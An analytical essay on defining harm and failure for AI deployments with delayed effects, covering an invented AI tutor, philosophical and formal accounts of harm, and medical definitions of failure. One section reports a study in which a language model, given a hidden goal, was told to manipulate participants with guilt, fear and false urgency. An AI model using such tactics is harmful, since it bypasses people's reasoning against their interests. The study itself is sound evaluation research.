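# Defining harm and failure for AI deployments whose consequences appear only later

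## Why can people agree on the facts and still disagree about whether an AI deployment failed?

Years after an AI system is deployed, two people may accept every figure about the deployment and still disagree about whether it failed, because they started from different definitions of harm and failure. Deploying a system means putting it to regular use, such as reading scans in a hospital, scoring defendants in a court, or teaching in a school. Harm means, roughly, that someone ends up worse off. Failure means, roughly, that the system does not do what it was brought in to do, or causes too much harm in doing it. The people who launch a deployment have to decide at the start what would count as either, though many deployments have effects that take months or years to appear.

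In an invented case, a school replaces its after-school mathematics homework club with an AI tutor for 200 fourteen-year-olds. A similar school nearby keeps its club for another 200 pupils, and a researcher follows both groups for five years.

| Time since launch | What the researcher counts | AI tutor | Homework club | Verdict on the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | Average homework mark | 80% | 70% | Success |
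| One year | Average mark in an exam without the tutor | 54% | 58% | Failure |
| Five years | Share of pupils who went on to study a mathematical subject | 36% | 30% | Success |

All three rows can be true together. The tutor may have given so much help that homework improved while pupils practised less. Private help may also have kept more pupils in the subject by sparing them the embarrassment of being wrong in front of classmates.

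### Four choices in any definition of failure

The verdict differs between rows of the table because each row counts a different event at a different time. Which event to count is one of four choices in every definition of failure, and it includes how to combine results across people. For example, an average score of 54 could come from 150 pupils who average 60 and 50 who average 36. Someone who looks at the average sees a small loss, while someone who counts the pupils left far behind sees a serious one.

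Another choice is the comparator, meaning what the outcome is compared with. The same exam result can count as a loss or a gain depending on this choice. The tutor's pupils averaged 54, four marks below the homework club's pupils. If pupils at a third school with no help after lessons averaged 51, the tutor's pupils did three marks better than they did. If the tutor's pupils had scored 46 on a similar paper a year earlier, they gained eight marks, though most children improve in a year whatever their school does.

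People can also disagree about the follow-up window, the period after deployment during which outcomes count. If the window closes at four weeks, the tutor is a clear success. A longer window captures more of the outcomes that matter, but it also leaves more time for other changes to affect the results. Over five years, pupils change teachers, families move, and the vendor replaces the model several times, so the last row of the table partly measures a product that is no longer sold.

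Finally, someone has to judge whether the deployment failed. The head teacher is thinking about the cost of the club, the vendor has a contract to renew, and the parents of the 50 weakest pupils have little reason to care about the average. Whoever judges usually makes the other three choices too, often without realizing it.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about definitions

A factual dispute would be about whether 54 is the right number or whether the tutor caused the gap. People might ask, for instance, whether the weakest pupils missed the exam or whether the two schools were alike to begin with. Better data can settle such questions, but more exam results cannot settle whether an exam matters more than later study.

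Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from social science that separates these arguments. It has four levels: a broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the measurements. For the tutor, the broad idea is learning. The definition might be "solves unfamiliar algebra problems without help after a year", the instrument is the exam paper with its marking scheme, and the measurements are 54 and 58. People can then argue over whether the definition captures what they mean by learning (what Wallach and colleagues call a conceptual debate) separately from whether the exam measures it validly (an operational debate). They add that without an explicit definition, the important choices are buried in scoring rules and software, where few non-specialists can challenge them. A parent with no opinion on a marking scheme may still have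 strong views on what the school should mean by learning.

A public argument of 2025 shows what happens when nobody keeps them apart. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, drew on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 business leaders and some 300 public AI projects. They reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into use. They called this a 95% failure rate, and newspapers repeated the number around the world. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, divided the same 5% by the 20% that had run a pilot and arrived at a success rate of 25%. Four-fifths of the organisations had never tried such a tool, and whether they belong in the sum is a question of definition. (The 25% has a weakness of its own. Challapally and colleagues warn that sample sizes differ between categories, and the division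 works only if the percentages share a base.)

Challapally and colleagues also chose what counted as success. In one place they count a tool as successful if users or executives described a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit; in another, if it went beyond the pilot with measurable indicators. They measured returns six months after the pilot and concede that this may be too short for complex systems. Wiblin points out that such a rule counts a project as a failure if it breaks even or will pay off next year. Wiblin also has factual objections, including that 5% of 52 interviews is two or three companies. Another objection is to the judges, because Challapally and colleagues work on the kind of AI agent technology that *The GenAI Divide* recommends as the solution.

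Around the same time, Korst and Puntoni (2025), in *Accountable Acceleration*, surveyed about 800 senior decision-makers at large American companies, and roughly three in four reported positive returns on generative AI. This does not refute the 5% figure, because the survey covered all kinds of generative AI and relied on leaders' own reports of returns. Among vice-presidents and above, 81% reported a positive return, compared with 69% of middle managers. That gap is sizeable given that both groups answered the same question, though some of it may arise because they see different projects. Respondents at companies with revenue above $2 billion were also more likely to answer that it was "too early" to say, in effect asking for a longer follow-up period.

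### Early measures and slow harms

An outcome is the event or state that people use to reach a final verdict on a deployment, such as the exam mark after a year. An early measure is something they can observe soon after deployment and use to predict or replace a late outcome, such as the homework mark at four weeks. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint. Early measures are attractive because they are available when someone has to decide, but relying on them is risky because a system can improve them without improving the outcome, as the hypothetical tutor did.

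Slow harms can be latent or cumulative, and evaluators have to look for each differently. A latent harm appears long after its cause, as when the tutor's vendor leaks pupils' personal records in the third week and a fraudster uses them six years later. To detect it, an evaluator needs a record of the incident and has to wait for its effects. A cumulative harm builds up from many uses or decisions, none of which looks harmful alone. For example, a pupil who takes a sensible hint on each of 300 problems may end the year unable to start a problem without one. There is no incident to record, so the evaluator needs the history of use and repeated observations of the person.

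*Affective AI Safety* (2026), a paper on emotional harms from language models, treats harms from a single reply, a conversation and long use as different in kind, on the grounds that the timescale affects what the harm is and whether the person can perceive it. If that is right, asking users whether a system has harmed them will tend to miss the harms that develop most slowly.

### Why the criteria cannot wait for the results

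People who have to decide whether a deployment has failed can rarely wait five years to see its consequences. The Department for Education's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, published in April 2026, sets out a plan for up to eight companies to begin testing AI tutors in schools in England that summer. Successful tools would be available nationally from 2027 and could be used by up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. A pupil in Year 9 in the summer of 2026 sits the national GCSE exams in 2028. Officials must therefore decide which tools are "successful" before many of the test pupils have taken the exams that matter most to them.

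They also have little earlier evidence to go on. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reported in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that the department cited research in which one-to-one tuition speeds up learning by about five months, but that the tutors in that research were human adults. Becky Francis, head of the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity behind the research, said the evidence on AI tutoring "is in its infancy".

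Contracts fix a definition even more firmly. Some American school districts now use outcomes-based contracts, in which part of a vendor's payment depends on success metrics the buyer sets, according to the National Student Support Accelerator's *Outcomes-Based Contracting for Tutoring*. A Michigan law makes such contracts a condition of access to a $50 million fund, according to FutureEd, an education policy group. The Southern Education Foundation's *Five Districts Are Experimenting With Holding Vendors to Strict Standards on Tutoring* describes early pilots that tied up to 40% of a contract's value to pupils' results, which some vendors had to show in as little as 12 weeks. In the invented school, a 12-week contract tied to homework marks would have paid the vendor in full about nine months before the exam.

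Some evidence supports these contracts. The trade publication K-12 Dive reports that WestEd, a research organisation, studied eight districts that adopted them early and found that services bought this way improved pupils' results in three of the districts. One of the successful services was an AI-based platform for English. The study covers only the school years 2022–23 to 2024–25, so it can show that a short window is workable but not whether the gains last.

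Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale with general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls it an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Settling criteria early helps people collect the data they will need later, though it does not remove the dilemma. The baseline is especially important, because a school that did not test its pupils before the tutor arrived cannot do so afterwards.

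### What evaluators measure

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 proposed measures of whether an AI system is fair, private, trustworthy and so on. The team searched two large computing databases for papers from January 2017 to August 2023, followed up citations and asked experts for additions, which produced 1,618 papers after they removed duplicates. At least two of four researchers screened each title and abstract, and the team then read 593 papers in full. They drew the measures from the 257 papers that were peer-reviewed and proposed a way to measure adherence to one of eleven ethical principles.

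Rismani and colleagues write that many of the measures are taken at a single point in time, but they give no count. They also found that none of the 257 papers discussed how its proposed measures could support long-term monitoring. The closest were a few papers on environmental harm, which tracked energy use or carbon emissions through training and deployment. Only 213 of the measures, about 27%, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to a harm that users later experienced.

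The review's search ended in 2023 and left out unpublished work and preprints, so the review largely predates the mass use of chatbots. Researchers have since followed chatbot users for weeks at a time. The review also describes what people propose to measure, which may differ from what companies do in private. Still, an organisation looking in this literature for a way to judge its system after five years would have found very little.

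### Trajectory neglect

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) offer an explanation for such gaps, which they call the "Trajectory Neglect Thesis". They argue that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use, because it focuses on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why gradual harms are harder to see.

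One reason is salience. A reviewer can copy a dangerous answer, inspect it and pass it to a colleague, while a slow loss of confidence or a growing reliance on an assistant may leave nothing comparable to inspect. Slow changes are also harder to attribute. People bring their own beliefs and troubles to an assistant, so if a user becomes more isolated, the assistant may have contributed, or the user may have turned to it out of loneliness, or both. The remaining reason is measurement. A test of outputs has a clear target and a repeatable score, but to study change in people, researchers have to choose the outcome, duration and baseline, and decide how much variation matters. Averages can hide a harmed minority, like the 50 pupils in the invented school, yet searching through subgroups can turn up patterns that are not real.

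Li and colleagues conclude from this that finding no unacceptable reply in a sample of outputs does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. This narrow conclusion seems hard to dispute. Their broader claim, that gradual harms receive too little attention compared with catastrophic ones, has weaker support. They argue for it largely by analogy with social media, which they present as a guide to what to investigate, and they do not measure how much attention each kind of harm receives. The review by Rismani and colleagues is consistent with this claim but covers only ethics measures.

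They also consider the objection that long studies are expensive and may delay useful systems. They propose matching the amount of evidence required to the system's role, so that a persistent personal adviser needs far more than a tool for one isolated task. Long studies also raise privacy concerns, since detecting a pattern may require keeping the conversations that users would least like anyone to keep.

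Li and colleagues qualify their own thesis: "Nor is every change in a user evidence of harm." Advice is often meant to change people, and a good assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. To find harm, an assessor has to name an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to the use of AI, and both the standard and the evidence should be open to challenge. Suppose a pupil in the invented school consults the tutor three times as often in spring as in autumn. The pupil could be growing dependent or more interested in mathematics, so the school can't establish harm from the rise in use alone. If it had said in advance that it would count a lower mark in the unaided exam as harm, it could compare the marks of pupils like this one with those of similar pupils in the homework club.

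## What counts as harm, and compared with what?

A school that promises to count a lower exam mark as harm still has to say what it will compare the mark with. It could use the mark the pupil would have got without the tutor, the mark the pupil got last year, or a pass mark that is the same for everyone. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about what to compare with when defining harm in general.

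### Three accounts of harm and one late loss

On the counterfactual account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. On the historical account, it harms them if it leaves them worse off than they were before. On the bad-state account, people suffer harm when they are in a bad state, such as pain or disability, and no comparison is needed. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, tests such accounts on imagined cases, the usual method in this debate.

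The data leak in the invented school is a good test because its effects arrive late. Suppose a pupil has £50 in savings at fourteen, when the vendor leaks her records. At twenty she has £3,000, and a fraudster uses the records to take £1,000 of it. The counterfactual account implies, as most people would expect, that the leak harmed her, because without it she would have £3,000 instead of £2,000.

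The historical account oddly implies that the leak did not harm the pupil, because she had £50 before the leak and has £2,000 after the fraud, so she is no worse off than before. The theft did harm her, since she had £3,000 the previous day. When an effect takes years to arrive, the person has usually changed for other reasons, and the gains that come with growing up can hide a loss. The historical account also misses harm that stops an improvement. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, describe a boy recovering from a long illness whose mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up no worse than he was when he took it, yet she has plainly harmed him. *What it means for an event to harm* still defends the account, pairing the earlier baseline with a theory of causation that does not reduce to "it would not have happened otherwise".

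On the bad-state account, the leak did no harm if having £2,000 at twenty is not a bad state, and it probably isn't. Rabenberg objects that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars and a genius whom a brain injury leaves with average intelligence have both lost something without ending up badly off. The account also has trouble with death, which matters for judging cancer screening, because painless killing does not normally put the victim in an intrinsically bad state, as Johansson and Risberg point out. The account is attractive in practice because an evaluator who sees that a school-leaver cannot read does not have to guess what would have happened at another school. But the evaluator still has to show that the tutor caused the problem, and that usually requires a comparison.

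### When the harm would have come anyway

Philosophers have worked most on the counterfactual account, and the best-known objection to it concerns preemption. Suppose an online shop leaked the same pupil's details a month after the vendor did, and the fraudster would have bought the shop's copy if the vendor's had not been for sale. The pupil would then have lost her £1,000 anyway, so on the counterfactual account the vendor's leak did her no harm. That seems wrong, because the fraudster used the vendor's copy. The problem is worse for late outcomes, because six years is plenty of time for something else to cause the same loss.

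One reply is to accept the verdict and say that an act does no overall harm if it only replaces something as bad or worse. Johansson and Risberg answer with a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both. But he could also have left Batman alone, and it's hard to believe that he did Batman no harm merely because he would otherwise have done something worse.

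Neil Feit, who defends the counterfactual account, argues instead that several events can harm a person together even if none does so alone. The pupil would have kept her money if neither company had leaked her records, so the two leaks together harmed her. This reply handles the case of the leaks well, though it lets each company deny that its own leak did any harm. It handles the tear gas case less well, because the worse attack never happened and so cannot be one of the events that harmed Batman.

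Other defenders adjust the comparison. Immerman proposes a revised counterfactual account in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, but Johansson and Risberg reply in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that it fails when someone performs several actions at once. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* limits the comparison to alternatives that are relevant to the question a situation raises about a person's interests. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg propose that to harm someone is to affect their well-being adversely, and that nothing more basic explains what this means. They concede that their analysis may be less illuminating than its rivals. It gives believable answers in the puzzle cases, but it doesn't help an evaluator determine whether a tutor affected its pupils adversely.

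There may also be no fact about what would have happened. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes involve chance, then on the standard reading of counterfactuals almost any event could count as anything from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Wingårdh's argument that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off nor true that he would not.

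This problem seems serious for one pupil over five years, but it is less serious for groups. A researcher can estimate that 200 pupils would have averaged 58 even without knowing what any one of them would have scored. An evaluator may therefore be able to show that a tutor lowered marks on average without being able to name any pupil whose mark it lowered.

Alastair Norcross goes further and denies that acts are harmful in themselves. On his view, we can say only that an act left someone worse off than they would have been under one named alternative, and better off than under another. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary practice of calling some acts harmful. Whether or not Norcross is right about the concept of harm, his approach is useful for writing criteria because it requires the writer to state the alternative.

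### Harm as an expected shortfall

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build the named alternative into a formula. They wanted a definition that a machine-learning system could use when choosing between actions, and they started from the counterfactual account. The user of the formula has to supply a model of what causes what, a measure of how good each outcome is for the person (its utility), and a default action to compare with. The harm of an action, given how things turned out, is then

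harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y\* is an outcome that might have followed from the default action, and U is utility. P(y\*) is the probability of y\* given everything known about the case, including what happened. For each y\*, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been, or zero if they would have been worse off, and averages these amounts weighted by P(y\*). To predict harm before acting, one averages again over the action's possible outcomes.

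Replacing negative numbers with zero stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. Richens and colleagues count the gains separately as benefit, and prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Someone who looks only at average results can see that difference but can't tell how much harm it includes.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. To compute the harm, they assume that three traits are independent: natural robustness to the disease (50% of patients), resistance to Treatment 1 (40%) and allergy to Treatment 2 (20%).

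| Out of 1,000 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 800 | 800 |
| Die | 200 | 200 |
| Die but would have lived untreated | 0 | 100 |
| Live but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |

The recovery rates are equal, but the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. Everyone who dies after Treatment 1 was resistant to it and not robust, so they would have died anyway. Of the 200 people who die after Treatment 2, half were robust and would have lived without treatment. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which matches the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the harm from the utility, so that a cautious doctor or algorithm prefers Treatment 1.

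The figure of 0.1 holds only if allergy and frailty are independent. If every allergic patient were also too frail to survive untreated, Treatment 2 would harm nobody. If every allergic patient would have survived untreated, it would harm 20% of patients. The death rates in a trial comparing both treatments with no treatment would be the same in all these cases. Richens and colleagues accept that identifying harm in their sense takes a causal model as well as outcome statistics, though they show how to calculate upper bounds without one. People who adopt this definition for a late outcome should therefore expect to report a range.

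### A definition based on causes

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a rival definition with two main conditions. The person must end up below a default level of utility, and the event, rather than some alternative, must have caused this outcome rather than a better one. The default is the well-being the person could reasonably expect, whereas Richens and colleagues use a default action.

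"Caused" here means actual causation in the technical sense. To test whether an event caused an outcome, we suppose the event didn't happen while holding some other facts as they really were, which lets the test handle preemption. In the two-leak case, the fraudster never used the shop's copy. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the vendor's leak, the pupil keeps her money, so the vendor's leak caused her loss.

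Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with an extended formula that lets the user ignore chosen causal routes, such as the one by which the vendor's leak made the shop's copy unnecessary. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the user too much freedom to pick the routes that produce the desired answer. Richens and colleagues object that judging harm by actual causation leads people to find harm where there is none. In their example, an officer does not swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. Had the officer tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. If one holds fixed that this other sniper did not fire, the officer's inaction becomes a cause of the death, although he could not have prevented it.

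The definitions also disagree about the two treatments. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm as how far the person's actual utility falls below the default or the better alternative, whichever of those two is lower. It takes recovery as the default and compares each treatment with every other option. All 200 deaths after Treatment 2 count as harm, because the treatment killed those patients before the disease could. Of the 200 patients who die after Treatment 1, 80% were not allergic to Treatment 2 and would have survived on it, so 160 deaths count. The harm is therefore 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2, compared with 0 and 10% under Richens and colleagues' definition.

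Richens and colleagues object that Treatment 1 never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment would, and that doctors would call it less effective for some patients, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues answer that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody and looks better than one that uses Treatment 2. The reply is that any action does no harm compared with itself, which doesn't make it a good choice. That reply is correct, but it relies on readers remembering the baseline, and people who repeat a published harm figure can easily leave the baseline out.

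### What the default does

Changing the default can reverse a decision even when the facts stay the same. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take a medication, which keeps her stable at a utility of 0.5, or have surgery, which restores her to 1 unless it kills her, leaving a utility of 0. If the risk of death is 10% and the default is full health, the medication harms her by 0.5 and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.1, so the surgery is less harmful. But if she has taken the medication for years and grown used to it, 0.5 may be a reasonable default. The medication then does no harm and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.05, so the medication is less harmful.

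The same thing can happen with a deployment that lasts for years. When a school introduces a tutor, the natural default to compare it with is the homework club. Five years later, few people remember the club and pupils expect the tutor, so taking it away may look like the harmful act. An evaluator who doesn't write down the default at the start will tend to use whatever people have got used to.

Defaults also reflect what people owe one another. Beckers and colleagues note that a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but arguably not in European countries where nobody expects one. They apply the same reasoning to a dispute about medical AI. A system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the system's reading with what a doctor would probably have found.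 The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, so the comparison should cover only what could have happened under that policy. Both sides may agree that a doctor would have caught the tumour and still disagree about whether the system harmed the patient.

The definition does not settle which side is right. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, but it leaves the hardest part of the decision to whoever chooses the default. The judgment also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car. The manufacturer considers only the fence and the crash, and concludes that the car spared him something worse. Bob adds a third option, in which the car alerts him and he steers clear. Similarly, a vendor that compares its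 product only with "no AI" leaves out the better product it could have built.

### Harm after one year and harm after ten

To apply either definition, someone has to decide when to measure the outcome. Suppose that for three years a pupil using an AI tutor scores two points lower each year on a well-being scale than they would have at the homework club, then one point higher each year for the next seven. At the end of the first year, the tutor has harmed the pupil by two points. Over ten years, the pupil loses six points and gains seven, so the tutor has helped on balance. If the evaluator discounts later years by 5% a year, as economists often do with future benefits, the ten-year total is about half a point below zero, which counts as harm.

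The amount of harm also depends on whether the years are added together before the rule of Richens and colleagues is applied. If the rule is applied to each year separately, the tutor caused six points of harm and seven of benefit. If it is applied once to the ten-year total, the tutor caused no harm. The total suits someone who cares about how a whole life goes, while the yearly figures suit someone who thinks three bad years starting at fourteen are a real injury whatever comes later. Reporting both is a sensible compromise, because a lifetime total alone conceals the harm to people whose bad years came first.

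Harm can also be missed when someone later makes up for the loss. Richens and colleagues imagine that a thief takes money from Bob and a kind colleague gives him the same amount. If the default is the sum he started with, Bob ends at the default, so the theft fails the first condition of Beckers and colleagues and counts as harmless. Similarly, a pupil might fall behind with an AI tutor and catch up because her parents pay for private lessons. An evaluator who looks only at her marks after five years would miss both the setback and the money her parents spent.

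### If long use changes what a person wants

The formulas also depend on someone's view of what is good. Richens and colleagues use the preferences of the person affected. Beckers and colleagues usually do too, but they allow exceptions, such as using a parent's view to judge whether going without ice cream harms a child. Neither definition includes a rule for preferences that change over time, and a system that people use every day for years may well change them.

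Suppose a writer who starts using an AI assistant rates her own slow work at 0.9 and quick AI drafts at 0.6. After five years of quick drafts, she rates them at 0.8 and slow work at 0.5. Compared with having kept writing slowly, she is 0.3 worse off by her earlier preferences and 0.3 better off by her later ones.

One reason to judge harm by a person's earlier preferences is that a product should not be able to pass the test by changing what the person wants. In Rabenberg's example of the genius, the brain injury might also reduce what she wants, so that average intelligence no longer frustrates her. He still thinks the injury harmed her, even though she has no complaint. But earlier preferences are often uninformed. A fourteen-year-old who wants never to see another equation may be glad at nineteen that a tutor changed his mind, yet judged by his original wishes, most of his education harmed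 him. People's wishes also change without AI, so the fair comparison would be with what the writer would have wanted at thirty-five if she had never used the assistant, which nobody can record.

The case for the later preferences is that the person at thirty-five has to live with the result and has tried both ways of working. But if her approval is enough, a system that lowers people's ambitions or makes them dependent on it will score well. There is also no obvious reason to stop at thirty-five, since at fifty she may regret how she spent those years.

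I would not judge harm solely by the preferences people had at launch or solely by those they have later. If the result is bad by both sets of preferences, the finding of harm is fairly secure. If the two conflict, it helps to ask how a person's preferences changed, and whether she would still endorse the change if she understood what caused it. This requires a record of what people wanted at launch, made at the time.

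### Wrongs in the process

Harm can also be judged by how a system changes someone's mind. A process harm is a wrong in how a system treats a person, whatever the consequences, and manipulation is the standard example. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers facts and arguments that the person can weigh. On this account, manipulation always involves some process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

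They give two reasons for measuring the process before release. Before a product has users, what it writes is the main thing an evaluator can reliably observe. And if manipulative language turned out to predict harmful effects, counting it could serve as an early warning. (The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulation only where significant harm results or is likely.)

The team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read a set of one-sided cards. The team gave the model a hidden goal. In one version they told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive people or invent facts. Afterwards participants rated their view again and chose whether to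 act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a cash bonus. The team used these small changes in views and behaviour to stand in for harmful outcomes, mainly because causing real injuries in an experiment would be unethical.

The researchers then had another language model search the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they had not. Both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. Their effects did not differ significantly, despite the difference in how often they used the cues. In finance and health, where the researchers did not count cues, the model with manipulative instructions did better than the one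 without them on at least one measure of belief.

The results varied by cue. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who read attacks on an out-group were more likely to. The team did not correct these exploratory correlations for the number of comparisons, so they may not replicate. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure process and outcome separately.

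On this evidence, a count of cues is a poor early measure of later injury. Nobody in these studies came to real harm, and the team's measure of success includes people convinced by ordinary arguments. The study also ended minutes after the conversation, so it cannot show whether cues matter after a year of use.

Defenders of a rule against manipulation can reply that manipulation is wrong even when it fails, just as lying to a friend is wrong even if the friend doesn't believe the lie. But "harm" may be a misleading word for this kind of wrong. Rabenberg says of a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars that if someone had stolen the money, the theft would have wronged her but would not have changed whether she suffered harm. A developer can reasonably forbid manipulation as a wrong, and such a rule has the advantage that people can check compliance from the first day. The developer should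 not, however, report a low count of manipulative cues as evidence that its users are unharmed.

### How far safety engineering should reach

Engineers who design aircraft, railways and chemical plants traditionally define safety more narrowly, as reducing the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, agree with critics that this definition is too narrow for AI and propose adding psychological harm. They point to social media, where evidence and debate about psychological risks led to new regulation.

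They do not cover systemic harms, such as the ways AI can reinforce existing injustice in a society. Some governments and researchers want safety work to include these harms. Fearnley and colleagues reply that this would create practical problems that current safety methods cannot solve. Their position naturally appeals to engineers, who need to know what hazard they are looking for and when they have reduced it enough. But if safety assessments leave out systemic harm and no other body addresses it, a hiring system could pass every assessment while steadily shutting one group out of work.

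The practical argument may also count against including cumulative psychological harms, because those are hard for engineers to trace too. Adding psychological harm to the list will therefore not reveal slow harms unless safety teams also follow the same people over time.

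## How has medicine defined failure that shows only years after treatment?

Safety teams that want to catch slow harms can learn from cancer doctors, who have long followed the same patients for years after treatment and published their disagreements about what should count as failure. Radiotherapy for prostate cancer is an especially useful case. Specialists agreed on a rule for failure in 1996, found that it made treatments with short follow-up look better than they were, and replaced it in 2005. Some now want to replace the 2005 rule too.

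### A blood test in place of a long wait

Prostate cancer often grows slowly, so a man whose treatment has failed may feel well for years. Doctors used to record a failure when the tumour grew back or cancer appeared elsewhere in the body, which is called clinical failure. In the mid to late 1980s they gained a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that both healthy and cancerous prostate cells produce. A rise in PSA after treatment can reveal returning cancer long before the man has symptoms. *Impact of Biochemical Failure Classification on Clinical Outcome* (Hamstra, Bae and colleagues, 2015) gives the slow course of the disease as the reason many studies now count PSA failures instead of clinical failures. The outcomes that matter to patients are still the spread of the cancer and death.

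After surgery, PSA is fairly easy to interpret. The surgeon removes the whole prostate, so the level should fall almost to zero, and a reading above about 0.2 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) suggests that some cancer remains. Radiotherapy leaves the prostate in place. Radiation kills cancer cells more readily than healthy ones, as *Evaluation of Recurrent Disease after Radiation Therapy* explains, so a man can be free of cancer and still produce PSA. The level also falls slowly, typically taking 17 to 32 months to reach its lowest point, which doctors call the nadir.

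Some early papers counted radiotherapy as successful if PSA was 4 or lower. A level of 4 can be normal before treatment, but researchers soon realised that it was too high for a gland damaged by radiation. Other teams chose other cut-offs, and reviewers later counted 99 definitions of failure in 208 articles on radiotherapy.

### Two rules and one patient

In 1996 the American Society for Therapeutic Radiology and Oncology (ASTRO) asked a panel of experts to agree on a single definition of failure after radiotherapy. Investigators from seven institutions presented their patients' results. The panel decided that radiotherapy had failed when PSA rose three times in a row after its lowest point (the nadir), and it dated the failure to the midpoint between the nadir and the first rise. According to *Markers of Toxicity and Response to Radiation Therapy*, the panel backdated the failure to try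 to record more accurately when it began.

The panel also warned that a PSA failure was not the same as a clinical failure and did not in itself justify more treatment, and that nobody had shown that any PSA definition could stand in for disease progression or survival. It asked researchers to follow patients for at least 24 months before publishing and to report separately on men with only one or two rises. According to the review *PSA After Radiation for Prostate Cancer*, the field adopted the three-rise definition but largely overlooked these two requests.

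A second conference met in Phoenix, Arizona, in January 2005, and Roach and colleagues (2006) set out its rule in *Defining biochemical failure following radiotherapy with or without hormonal therapy*. Under this rule, treatment has failed when PSA reaches 2 ng/mL or more above its lowest level (the nadir), and the date of failure is the date of that reading.

The table applies both rules to an invented patient who has a blood test every six months.

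| Months since treatment | PSA (ng/mL) | ASTRO rule | Phoenix rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.5 | Nadir | Nadir, so failure is at 2.5 |
| 24 | 0.8 | First rise | 0.3 above nadir |
| 30 | 1.2 | Second rise | 0.7 above nadir |
| 36 | 1.7 | Third rise: failure, dated to month 21 | 1.2 above nadir |
| 42 | 2.6 | Already failed | 2.1 above nadir: failure, dated to month 42 |

His doctor would identify the failure only six months sooner under the ASTRO rule than under Phoenix, yet the two recorded dates of failure are 21 months apart. A trial that reports how many men were free of failure at three years would count him as a failure under ASTRO and a success under Phoenix.

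### Why backdating flatters short follow-up

The ASTRO rule looks stricter in this patient's case, but it becomes more lenient when researchers publish before all their patients have had time for three rises.

Suppose a hospital treats 50 men in January 2001 and another 50 in January 2002, and all of them follow the PSA path in the table. In January 2004 the hospital publishes its two-year results under the ASTRO rule. The first 50 men have reached month 36 and had three rises, so they count as failures at month 21. The other 50 have reached month 24 and had only one rise, so they count as free of failure. The reported two-year rate of freedom from failure is therefore 50%. By January 2005 the second group has also had three rises, so their failures are dated to month 21 too. The two-year rate drops to zero, although no PSA reading from anyone's first two years has changed.

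If the hospital instead dated each failure to the third rise, it would report that 100% of the men were free of failure at two years and none at three. It would report the same figures a year later, though the three-year figure would then be based on 100 men instead of 50. Thames, Kuban and colleagues (2003) make the general point in *Comparison of alternative biochemical failure definitions based on clinical outcome* that short follow-up makes an estimate less precise but biases it only if researchers backdate failures.

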